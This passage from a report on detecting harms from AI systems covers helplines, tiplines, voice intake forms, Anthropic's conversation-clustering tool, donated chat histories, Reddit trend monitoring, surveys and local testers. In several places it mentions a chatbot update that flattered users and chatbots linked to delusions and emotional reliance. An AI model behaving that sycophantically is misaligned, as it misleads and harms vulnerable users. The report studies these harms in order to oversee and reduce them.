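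This comparison doesn't prove that popularity made the difference. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were harder to fix, because OpenAI couldn't end them by restoring the previous week's model. OpenAI mentions internal signals alongside user feedback, so it is unclear how much the public complaints contributed. Still, complaints about a fault that affects only Hausa speakers using an offline model are unlikely to spread on X, however serious the fault is.

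Companies' own monitoring software misses problems too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

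The people in this study include Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, and most of the serious incidents were slow or failed services. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as a nonsensical answer or a broken content filter. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring may have improved since. The study is therefore weak evidence about harm to the public, but it shows that monitors can miss a bad answer that arrives on time, because they detect failures that someone has defined, such as a rising error rate. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported the bad output.

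### Designing a channel

The hypothetical health chatbot for rural northern Nigeria would need a reporting channel, and whoever sets it up would have six decisions to make.

Whoever runs a reporting channel first has to choose which system it covers. Reports about one system are easier to combine because they may share a cause, while complaints about a chatbot, a bank's model and a police camera probably don't. But many people don't know which system harmed them, so a public phone line should accept all reports and have staff sort them by system afterwards. Staff should also try to find out when the harm happened and which version of the system was involved. Otherwise, a fault introduced by last week's update would be hard to notice among months of reports about the older version.

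Limiting a reporting channel to users makes reports easier to check, because the company can look up the conversation. But the people harmed are often not users, and those who are hurt most may be unable to report. In 2025, 491 of the 3,012 new cases at a Pakistani helpline for online abuse came from someone calling on another person's behalf (Sarwar, Sajjad and Basit, 2026, *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report*). In one case, a man called for his sister, who was being blackmailed by a former partner and was too afraid to speak. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites similar evidence from an emergency department, where staff identified most new incidents but patients and families helped to find others. Accepting reports from relatives and bystanders brings in more duplicates and second-hand accounts, but this is acceptable as long as each record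 shows who made the report.

Choosing who runs the reporting channel is harder, because the people best able to fix a system often have the most reason to ignore reports about it.

| Who runs it | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It has the logs, knows what changed and can fix the system | It can ignore or hide what it learns |
| The deployer, such as a hospital | It knows the setting and can change how staff use the system | It sees only its own cases, and may share the blame |
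| The state | It can order changes | People may fear it, and it may be defending its own system |
| An independent group | Victims may trust it more, and it can go to the press or to court | It has no logs and can't fix anything itself, and its funding may run out |

India's Department of Telecommunications cut off 3.95 million phone connections on the basis of 793,000 citizen reports of suspected fraud (DoT, 2026). That is about five connections per report, and some may have belonged to innocent people, so a reporting channel that can get people's phones cut off also needs a quick way to appeal.

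Independent groups have to rely on persuasion. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers. Drivers used the resulting statistics to organise and influence legislation. But UberCheats, a browser extension that drivers used to check their pay, no longer exists.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds that few reporting systems work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them, because people won't report their own mistakes to someone who may fine them. This matters more for nurses and engineers than for victims, who may well want someone punished. CSET recommends combining voluntary and public reporting with mandatory reports from companies. For the Hausa chatbot, a local health organisation could take calls from the public, and the company could run a confidential line for clinic staff. A written agreement could give the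 health organisation access to the logs when it needs them.

The fourth decision is what to ask. More detail makes a fault easier to reproduce, but some callers give up with each extra question. The right amount of detail depends on what the channel is meant to detect. One method for detecting discrimination in loans, described by Dai and colleagues, needs only the applicant's demographic group and the fact that they complained. A hospital that tests an AI note-taker needs the notes, the doctor's corrections and a comment.

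One person can read and pool a few dozen reports a week, and software can group thousands by topic. Either way, the reports should also be broken down by who was affected. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination through individual cases, and it looked like a general risk. Later analysis of VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine injuries, showed that it was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that a breakdown by group from the start would have shown this sooner. Statistical tests can help determine whether a cluster is more than chance, but only if the records contain enough detail to reveal the cluster.

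Finally, someone has to decide in advance what finding will require action. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must answer the customer. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from any pattern. VAERS, by contrast, is meant to find patterns, and an unusual number of reports about one vaccine leads to an investigation.

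The Hausa channel could adopt two written rules. If one credible report describes life-threatening advice, a doctor would review it the same day. If three unconnected households send similar reports within a month, the chatbot would be tested again, and a named doctor could suspend it. These thresholds are only a starting point, but they would make it harder to treat each case as isolated, as officials did in the Dutch benefits affair.

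Many software companies already have *flaw-disclosure* schemes, which let outsiders report defects under agreed rules, and *bug bounties*, which pay them for it. Both tend to produce precise reports that an engineer can act on. But bounties usually aim to fix one bug at a time, and they reward skill at breaking software, which few victims have. A mother who suspects that a chatbot gave her the wrong dose can't be expected to reproduce the error. If several callers describe the same problem, though, the reporting channel can ask a researcher to reproduce it and submit it to the company as a flaw.

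### Tiplines, helplines and a map

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit runs a *tipline*, a WhatsApp number where anyone can forward a suspicious recording. It opened in March 2024, shortly before a national election. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), written by the unit's head, reports that the tipline had received hundreds of different audio and video files by that August. A bot guides users in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. Staff run suspicious files through several detection programs, and if at least three indicate AI manipulation, outside experts examine the file. The unit then publishes its assessment and sends it to the person who sent the file.

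The tipline received fewer full deepfakes than videos with a synthetic voice added, many of which used real footage and basic editing. Raina notes that detection programs are less reliable for audio, especially when there is music or noise in the background. The three-program rule may therefore miss some of the most common fakes, so it would make sense to send experts a random sample of the files that don't meet it. The reports also had some practical effect, as ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, banned several users after the unit alerted it.

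Unlike tiplines, which attract people who doubt what they have seen, helplines attract people who have been hurt. The Digital Rights Foundation, a women-led organisation, opened its helpline in Pakistan in 2016 and has taken 23,032 cases since. The helpline received 3,012 new cases in 2025, 2,696 of them by phone and nearly all the rest by email or social media. Only 32 of the new cases involved generative AI or deepfakes, and women reported 30 of them. That was fewer than in 2024, which began with a surge of AI-generated images of women politicians and journalists around the February election, according to Dawn's *From fake profiles to deepfake porn*. Sarwar and colleagues caution that a fall in cases doesn't mean the harm is declining.

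An image doesn't have to be sexual to cause serious harm. The helpline recorded 361 cases of what it calls image-based abuse, which often involves an ordinary photograph of a woman with a suggestive caption or song that damages her reputation. Software that searches for nudity would not catch such photographs. It would presumably also miss an AI-made picture of a fully clothed woman in a stranger's arms, which could put her in danger in some families.

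The foundation found another harm by monitoring social media. During the floods of September 2025, people shared sexualised AI images showing women as distressed flood victims. A helpline is unlikely to receive reports of such images if the women in them don't exist, because there is no victim to recognise herself and call.

In India, the RATI Foundation runs a similar helpline, Meri Trustline. About 10% of its cases involve AI-manipulated images, according to StopVAW's *India* (2025), compared with about 1% at the Pakistani helpline. The Pakistani helpline also handles many hacking and financial fraud cases, so the difference doesn't mean that such abuse is ten times as common in India. NWMI, a network of women journalists, reports that most of the women who bring deepfake cases to Meri Trustline are not celebrities. Helpline records can therefore show that a known harm has reached a new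 group.

In August 2024, an online map in South Korea marked schools whose pupils had reportedly appeared in sexual deepfakes shared on Telegram, a messaging app. It soon showed several hundred schools, so pupils who might have thought their school was an exception could see that it wasn't. But the map relied on reports from the public, so a single mark was weak evidence about that school. Naming a small school can also come close to naming the victim. Publishing totals by district would reduce that risk and keep most of the benefit.

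Existing services in Africa and Latin America could take on this work. SaferNet runs a helpline for online abuse in Brazil, and the fact-checking organisation Africa Check has used voice notes to answer rumours forwarded on WhatsApp, so that people who can't read can follow the answers. Neither began as a service for AI harms. The Pakistani helpline also received 75 cases from abroad in 2025, including some from Brazil, Tanzania and Egypt, although some of these callers were probably Pakistanis living overseas.

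### An intake form for use by voice

The form below is for a phone line or a visit to a clinic. A person reads the questions aloud in the caller's language, and none of the questions mentions AI.

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Are you safe and well enough to talk? If not, when can we call, and what should we say if someone else answers? | Deals with emergencies first, and protects people who share a phone |
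| What happened? Start wherever you like. | Records the story before anyone puts it in a category |
| Did it happen to you or to someone else? | Lets relatives and neighbours report |
| When did you first notice it, and is it still going on? | Makes room for slow harms that have no single date |
| What were you using, or which office or company were you dealing with? | Helps to identify the system; the colour of an app's icon may be enough |
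| What is different in your life since then? | Finds losses that the caller doesn't think of as harm |
| Has it happened to anyone else you know? You don't need to give names. | Gives an early hint of a pattern |
| What would help you now? | Makes the call useful to the caller |
| May we use your story, without your name, to look for others like it? | Asks for consent separately from offering help |
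| How can we safely tell you what we find? | Makes feedback possible |

After the call, the staff member adds the likely system, how certain it is that AI was involved, and the type of harm. The list of types must include "none of these", with space for a one-line description. Every week, someone reads all the "none of these" reports together.

Suppose a woman calls the Hausa line and says that her mother-in-law now asks the chatbot whether to let her go to the clinic, and that it usually recommends rest. Each answer may be medically reasonable, so her complaint would not fit a recorded menu that begins "press 1 for wrong advice." The open question lets her describe how a chatbot helps one family member control another, a harm that may not be on any list. If two more women describe the same thing, the person who reads the reports each week has a pattern to investigate. Keeping the callers'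 original words also lets someone reclassify the calls once the harm has a name.

### Why people don't report, and why some reports mislead

Fear stops many people from reporting. In a study of women in public life described by Lokmat Times, only 25% of respondents had reported online violence to the police. In Pakistan, women who report can face shaming, lose their phones or suffer violence from relatives. To pursue a complaint with the national cybercrime agency, they usually have to visit one of its offices, which are in only 15 cities. A journalist who covered such cases told the helpline that several women had their personal data exposed after they complained to the agency. A reporting channel can reduce the danger by collecting few personal details, calling only at agreed times and never leaving a message that someone else could read.

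People also stop reporting when nothing seems to happen. The same journalist had complained to the agency about fake accounts in her name. The agency kept the case open for almost a year, then closed it because it couldn't trace the accounts. The Indian tipline sets a good example by sending its assessment to the person who asked. A channel should tell each caller when to expect an answer and reply by that date, even if staff have found nothing yet.

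Some reports are false, and organised groups can flood a channel. In Pakistan, coordinated campaigns already target transgender people online and could use a reporting system against them. The number of reports alone should therefore never trigger a punishment or a shutdown. Staff can call back a random sample of the people who sent reports and check whether similar reports come from people who don't know each other. Honest mistakes may be less of a problem than companies fear. In Chen and colleagues' study, 6.6% of the incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors, although many of the people reporting were engineers.

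The most persistent problem is that the people who report are often better off than those who don't. Punjab has a little over half of Pakistan's population but accounted for 69.5% of the helpline's cases, while Balochistan, a much poorer province, accounted for 3%. Only 58% of Pakistani women own a mobile phone, against 93% of men. The helpline is open from nine to five on weekdays, which must also exclude some people who can't make a private call during the day. Evening hours and regular visits to clinics and markets would probably bring in more new callers than a website, which would mostly help those who already have access.

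### The burden on victims

A reporting channel that only collects information is unfair to victims, because they have to relive what happened and the company that hurt them gets free testing. It is best to offer help first and treat the report as a by-product. Meri Trustline offers free support by phone, WhatsApp and email and helps to remove images, according to Aarambh India's *Meri Trustline*. A TARSHI article on Meri Trustline's cases similarly says that help begins with being heard rather than with reporting.

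Good design can also spare victims some of the work of reporting. When a child contacts Meri Trustline about a sexual image, a counsellor can send a single-use link to a secure page where the child can submit the image directly to analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse. A reporting channel should avoid making people repeat themselves, and it should still help people who don't want their story used for research. Once it has enough detailed accounts to establish how a harm happens, staff can just count further cases unless a caller wants to say more or describes something different. Companies still have a duty to look for harm themselves, even when victims have a good way to report it.

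Helpline work is also hard on the people who answer the calls. Sarwar and colleagues cite research on emergency call handlers and crisis-line volunteers in which around 28% reported symptoms of depression. An analyst who had worked at a helpline for about five years told them she rarely had time to recover between difficult calls. Helplines should budget for enough staff to allow breaks, because experienced staff are often the first to recognise that a call is unlike any they have had before.

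## Searching for harms that nobody reports

People don't report losses they haven't noticed, and few would complain about a chatbot they have grown fond of. Investigators can't rely on reporting channels to find these harms and have to search for them. They can analyse conversations that developers store, read public posts, survey a whole population, or pay local people to test a system.

### Analysing stored conversations

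Companies that run chatbots on their own servers keep records of the conversations, called *usage logs*. No team could read millions of messages a day, and most users wouldn't want one to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to leave the reading to language models. It works in six steps:

1. The tool draws a random sample of conversations with Claude.
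2. A small, cheap model reads each one and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, in a sentence or two without names or other private details.
3. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
4. The tool discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few different users.
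5. A larger model reads some of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

Staff can then browse the groups on a map and colour them by another attribute, such as language. They don't have to name a subject in advance, so they may find one that nobody expected. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

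The tool is most useful when a harm is visible only across many conversations. In one run, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

Analysts also used the tool to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters. They compared how worrying a model rated each group of conversations with how often the filters had flagged that group, then examined the groups where the two disagreed. The filters often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs. The same comparison would work for any two imperfect detectors, and analysts can use it to find mistakes that neither would reveal alone.

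Most of these published examples concern people who misused Claude. To find people whom Claude had harmed, an analyst would need to ask the model a different question, such as whether the user mentions that earlier advice went wrong. Even then, the logs contain only what people type, so if someone takes the wrong dose and never returns to the conversation, the logs will not show what happened.

### How log analysis copes with small languages

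Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. It assigned 94% of them to the correct subject out of 20, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95.4% in English to 92.7% in Georgian. On a separate set of invented conversations about worrying subjects, overall accuracy was 84%.

The small gap between languages is encouraging, but Claude wrote the test conversations. The test therefore provides little evidence about languages that Claude writes badly, or about real users who misspell words and mix two languages in a sentence. Afrikaans was the only language in the test that originated in sub-Saharan Africa.

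Having few conversations in a language is probably a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Suppose an analyst samples a million conversations, of which 20 are in Hausa, and the tool discards groups of fewer than 50. Even if all 20 describe the same new harm, they can't form their own group, so the tool will either drop them or file them under some larger subject. The analyst can avoid this by running the tool on a sample of only Hausa conversations, but must first think to do so.

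The developer can collect enough conversations cheaply. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.002% of conversations in the United States broke its rules on elections. At that rate, an analyst would need 2.5 million conversations to find 50 examples, which would cost about $1,200 at the 2024 price. Anthropic can now also produce figures for a single country. In 2024, the tool did not support analysis by location, which protected users but made it impossible to compare English speakers in Lagos with those in London.

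Some people are missing from the logs. The published studies leave out business customers, so they would not cover a clinic's chatbot built on Claude. Developers also receive no data from small models that run offline.

### Surveillance by an interested party

In log analysis, a company examines what people tell its chatbot, including about their illnesses, debts and marriages. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Companies also choose which questions to ask of the data and which answers to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing such data.

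OpenAI and Microsoft have published analyses of their own users too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that these studies mostly describe whole populations of users, so they don't show how one person's use changes over time. They also tend to cover questions that interest the company, often about work and productivity.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study their own questions. The groups came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The contracts let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and anything that would help people break its rules, so the researchers could publish unflattering results. The Stanford group found that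 people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

The pilot only partly answers the objection. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company chose groups it already knew, reviewed every result before handing it over, and had the final say on what to share. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. None of this suggests that Anthropic hid embarrassing findings, but nobody outside the company can check.

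Outsiders never see the conversations, so they also can't check whether the tool has described them correctly. The answers depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. Anthropic's staff refine a question over several weeks, but the outside groups had to practise on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted them.

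A badly worded question can lead researchers to report a harm that doesn't exist. If they ask a model what went wrong in each conversation, it will report a problem, however trivial, in every one. Anthropic therefore advises them to include "nothing notable" as an answer. It also warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the tool is instructed to prefer descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. Researchers should check further before publicising an alarming group title.

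The evidence on privacy is mixed. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and could not. But *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports that the researchers extracted private medical details from invented chats in their own copy of the tool, so its protections reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which should make individuals safer but will make harms to small communities harder to find.

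Analyzing users' conversations is surveillance, as critics say, and a company's assurance that it found nothing is weak evidence. But banning the analysis would be worse, because some patterns can't be found any other way. A regulator could instead test the tool without reading anyone's messages. It could pay Hausa speakers to write several hundred conversations, hide a particular harm in some of them, and have the company run the tool on all of them. If the tool misses the harm, its failure to find harm in real Hausa conversations shouldn't reassure anyone.

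### Asking users to donate their histories

Researchers can also get real conversations without the developer's help. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, which they can then share with researchers. Karnam and colleagues collected 825,672 exchanges with ChatGPT from 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France, paying each person at most $12, or $3,600 in total.

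The histories covered almost two years per person on average, long enough to show gradual changes that nobody would report. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The suggestions may just have improved, but people may also have been letting the system decide what to think about, and the histories alone can't show which explanation is right.

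People who donate their chat histories can also fill in questionnaires, so researchers can link what they type to how they are doing. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) gave a standard depression questionnaire to 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. The 195 with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined, compared with 5.3% for the others. They also used ChatGPT more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. But ChatGPT referred them to a professional in 16.9% of their conversations about health, about the same as the 16.0% for the others.

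If the finding is right, it is a good example of a harm that no helpline would record, since people rarely complain about advice they weren't given. But the finding is tentative, because a language model labelled the conversations and nobody checked those labels against human judgement. It is also unclear how often ChatGPT should have referred people, because many of the conversations were about ordinary health questions.

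Sehgal and colleagues also tested whether a program could tell from language alone who had symptoms of depression. Of the people flagged by the best version, only 34% had symptoms, compared with 25% of the whole sample. Companies shouldn't use such a program to secretly screen users for depression, because it would miss half of those affected and wrongly label many others.

Donated histories are too few to reveal rare harms. By the rule of three, 300 donors are likely to include a victim only if the harm affects at least 1 user in 100. Donors are also volunteers, and Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT once and had a terrible experience. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, so researchers can use the method outside rich countries. They could also use donations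 to check a developer's figures, by running the same analysis on the donated conversations and the developer's own.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Public posts are the easiest source for outsiders to get. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studied 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, from December 2022 to November 2025.

The researchers used a program to find 128 recurring themes in the posts, without starting from a list of harms. The program used at most four themes to describe any one post. A language model then named each theme and assigned posts to it. The researchers plotted each theme's share of the posts over time and fitted straight lines whose slope could change only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases.

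The share of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about attachment to ChatGPT or companionship with it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both themes began to grow when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Only 364 posts belonged to both themes, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. People who wrote about therapy worried more about privacy, while those who wrote about companionship complained more often that the model had got worse.

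The match with GPT-4o is less exact than it looks because the lines could bend only on release dates. The method could not have found a turning point in, say, March 2024. OpenAI had also given ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that April, which may have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues don't claim to have proved that GPT-4o was the cause.

### Could anyone have noticed at the time?

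Dai and colleagues then replayed the posts day by day to see when an automatic monitor would have raised an alarm. The monitor learned its first 64 themes from the forum's first 16 weeks. One of them, in March 2023, was already about using ChatGPT as a therapist.

The monitor checks whether its current themes still describe new posts well. If they don't, it learns a new set, which happened only three times in three years. It also checks whether a theme that someone has chosen to watch has grown by more than 5% over its past level. Checking every day would normally produce false alarms sooner or later, but the monitor uses a statistical test that keeps the chance of ever raising one below a fixed limit, here 10%.

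The alarm for therapy went off on 29 October 2024, more than five months after the release of GPT-4o but six months before the sycophantic update drew public attention to the model's behaviour. Dai and colleagues conclude that the information was available "if anyone had been paying attention".

But an analyst in 2024 would have found this harder than the replay suggests. The researchers picked the therapy themes by hand, when they already knew what had happened. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at around the same time, and it would have looked harmless. The alarm also depended on the set of themes that the monitor learned in April 2024. The therapy theme from March 2023 never triggered an alarm, because it described later posts too poorly.

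Others had also noticed the subject by then. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, discussed emotional reliance as a possible risk, and *The Washington Post* ran an article on AI therapy four days before the alarm. The monitor would mainly have added evidence that the use was growing steadily, which a few anecdotes could not provide.

The alarm would not have shown that anyone was being hurt, either. A fifth of the posts about therapy alone were personal stories of how ChatGPT had helped. To find out whether any of these people were being harmed, someone would still have had to read the posts and talk to the people who wrote them.

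The forum did give a better idea than usage figures of how much people cared. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users posted 1,332 complaints in about a week about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these involved emotional support or attachment, yet OpenAI's researchers had estimated that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social or emotional issues.

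Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People who were harmed without using ChatGPT have little reason to visit a forum about it, and a Hausa speaker with a shared phone is unlikely to post there in English. The researchers also left out posts with fewer than two comments and gave more weight to popular ones when learning the themes. This keeps out spam but also removes some early warnings, because the first person to describe a new harm may well get no reply. An investigator looking for new harms should also read a random sample of the excluded posts.

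In other countries, the equivalent might be a Facebook group, a radio phone-in or a public Telegram channel. The method should work on any large collection of dated text if a language model can reliably label text in that language. Private WhatsApp groups raise an ethical problem because their members haven't agreed to be studied.

### Evidence that ordinary use changes people

To show that a chatbot causes emotional reliance, researchers need to compare similar people who use it in different ways. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day experiment, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Some had to discuss personal matters, others impersonal ones, and the rest could talk about anything.

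| Topic of the daily conversation | Preference for a human listener | Preference for an AI listener |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Anything | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Impersonal | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

The group that discussed impersonal topics matters most for the argument, because its results make it unlikely that ChatGPT use alone, or the passing of a month, explains the shift. But the experiment measured which listener people said they would prefer, not whom they turned to. It also doesn't establish that the change was bad for them. The change may have been good for those with nobody to talk to.

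Shi and colleagues argue that many people get emotional support from AI without looking for it. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions being upset, and gets a kind reply. If this is right, investigators who study only companion apps will miss most of the people affected.

Shi and colleagues report that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support, while around 25% of users in a representative American survey said they had turned to AI for it. Both figures can be right. If a quarter of users seek support in one out of eight conversations, it will account for about 3% of all conversations. Companies should publish the share of users as well as the share of conversations, because the share of conversations alone makes a common experience look rare.

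### Surveys that ask about experiences

Surveys can reach people who have never used a chatbot. They work best when the questions are about what happened to the respondent rather than about AI. A farmer can say whether a lender turned him down and whether anyone explained why, even if he doesn't know that software made the decision.

Interviews can show what users hope for and fear from AI, but they miss non-users who are harmed by it, such as a woman whose neighbour made a fake picture of her. This is true even of very large projects, like the one described on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, which gathered the views of nearly 81,000 Claude users in many languages.

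A survey of the wider population can uncover harm that goes unreported, such as fake sexual images of children. In February 2026, UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, published results from a study in 11 countries, conducted with ECPAT, a network against the sexual exploitation of children, and the police organisation INTERPOL. Children's answers indicated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25. By comparison, the Pakistani helpline received 32 cases of any kind involving generative AI or deepfakes in all of 2025.

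Adults report the problem as well. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. In it, 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% admitted to having made, shared or threatened to share such images. No count of complaints could have shown the second figure. The two surveys used different questions and age groups, so their results don't show that children are at greater risk than adults.

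Sampling error makes comparisons between countries difficult. If 40 out of 1,000 children surveyed say yes, the true rate is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. Two countries with survey results of 4% and 3% may therefore have the same true rate.

Mistaken answers are a bigger problem for rare harms. Suppose that 0.5% of people have suffered a harm, and that 1% of the others say they have because they misread the question or weren't paying attention. About 1.5% of respondents will then report the harm, and two-thirds of those reports will be mistaken. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion. Interviewers can reduce them by asking everyone who says yes to describe briefly what happened.

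The wording of a survey question also affects which harms get counted. A child can answer "Has anyone used AI to make a sexual image of you?" only if they know how somebody made the picture. It would be better to ask first whether anyone has made or changed a picture so that the child seemed to be naked or doing something sexual, and then how the child thinks it was done. The Pakistani helpline's cases suggest that the word "sexual" may be too narrow, so a survey in Pakistan should also ask about any picture that caused trouble with family or neighbours.

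Some victims will still say no, because they don't know that the image exists or because a parent is in the room. Letting people answer privately on a tablet, with the questions played through headphones if they can't read, should help when a parent is present. Interviewers also need to be able to offer help on the spot, because a child may be telling someone for the first time.

A survey with a fixed list of questions can only count harms that somebody has already named. An open question, such as "Has a phone, an app or a decision by an office caused you serious trouble this year?", can reveal harms that are not on the list, but someone has to read thousands of answers. Adding three or four questions to a household survey that the government already runs costs far less than a new national survey, which may take more than a year.

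### Testing by people who know the place

Testers can find a failure before it has hurt anyone. Companies often test centrally, by translating a list of dangerous requests into many languages and having a model judge the answers. This is fast, but the list covers only the dangers its English-speaking writers thought of.

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages. Local testers could recognise a stereotype about a region or an ethnic group that an outsider would read as a neutral remark.

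A small team can do the same for a single system. For the health chatbot in northern Nigeria, the company might hire ten people from the district, including a midwife, a traditional healer, a teacher and someone who can't read. On the first day, each would ask the chatbot whatever they or their neighbours would really ask. On the second, they would all ask the same questions, so the company could compare their judgements of the answers. On the third, they would discuss the worst answers and what would have happened next in a real household.

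Discussion between testers helps show how a bad answer could lead to an injury. A central tester might approve the advice to "rest and drink fluids", but a midwife may know that some husbands would take it as a reason not to pay for transport to the clinic. When testers disagree, the company should record both views instead of averaging them, and ask a doctor to review the answer.

Choosing testers with different lives matters more than hiring a large number of them. Adding testers helps when any of them could run into a particular failure. If each has a 20% chance of finding it, five testers have a 67% chance between them, and ten have an 89% chance. But if only a midwife would ask the question that causes the failure, twenty teachers will probably miss it.

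Testers can't discover every harm in three days. They know they are testing, so they won't become attached to the chatbot or stop seeing their friends. They also can't predict every use people will find for it. The company could therefore start in two or three villages and meet the same testers every fortnight to review the strangest answers people have received. It would need to repeat the shared questions after each update, because a new version may fail where the old one didn't.

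### Choosing a method

| Method | Speed | Cost | Privacy risk | Can it reveal a harm nobody has named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Days for the developer; about six months in Anthropic's pilot for outsiders | About 50 cents per 1,000 conversations, once the tool exists | High: the developer can examine everything that users typed | Yes, if enough users mention it |
| Public posts | Daily | Low | Moderate: posts are public, but their writers didn't expect a study | Yes, if people think it worth posting about |
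| Population surveys | Often a year or more | High, unless added to an existing survey | Moderate: a relative may overhear | Only through open questions |
| Local testers | Days or weeks | Moderate, mostly wages | Low, if testers use invented cases | Yes, if it follows from an answer they can see; rarely if it builds up slowly |

For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, logs and public posts are the obvious places to start, because they can reveal a pattern of harm within days. Surveys can then show how many people it affects, including people who never use the chatbot.

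The order is different in the Hausa-speaking district. The model runs offline, so the developer has no logs, and the chatbot stores no histories for users to donate. Few people there are likely to post about it publicly. The company would have to rely on local testers, a few questions in the next household health survey, and health workers who sit with volunteers while they use the chatbot and ask them a week later what they did with the advice.

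## Deciding when reports point to a real and new harm

A helpline that sets aside every report that fits no category will soon have many of them. Most will be unrelated, but a few may be the first cases of a new harm. A *signal* is a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify an investigation but does not yet prove harm. To find one, someone has to sort the reports into related sets, check whether any group of people is affected unusually badly, and then ask whether the AI system is the cause.

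### Grouping reports and naming the groups

Two people can sort a few hundred reports by hand. Each reads every report and writes a short label for what happened, without starting from a list. Social scientists call this *open coding*. The two then merge labels that mean the same thing and write a one-sentence definition of each group. Finally, each sorts the reports again using only the definitions. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague to use for counting reports.

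People reviewing reports of harm agree on events more easily than on interpretations. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 accounts from people who believed a chatbot had damaged their own or a relative's mental health. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected the accounts through a web form. Two clinicians coded each account, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 1.00 for death by suicide and 0.74 for admission to hospital, but only 0.52 for whether the person had delusions (fixed false beliefs) and 0.35 for whether the illness was new. Definitions of harm should therefore rely on events where possible.

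The questions on a form also affect how reports are grouped. The Human Line Project asked relatives whether the person had described the AI as conscious, alive or real, and listed "Psychosis" and "Delusions" among the harms to tick. The most common theme in the accounts with delusions was a belief that the AI was conscious (47 of 102), probably partly because the form asked about it.

Software can group thousands of reports by similarity, as Anthropic's tool does with conversations. Someone should then read about twenty random reports from each group, and a sample of those the software left out.

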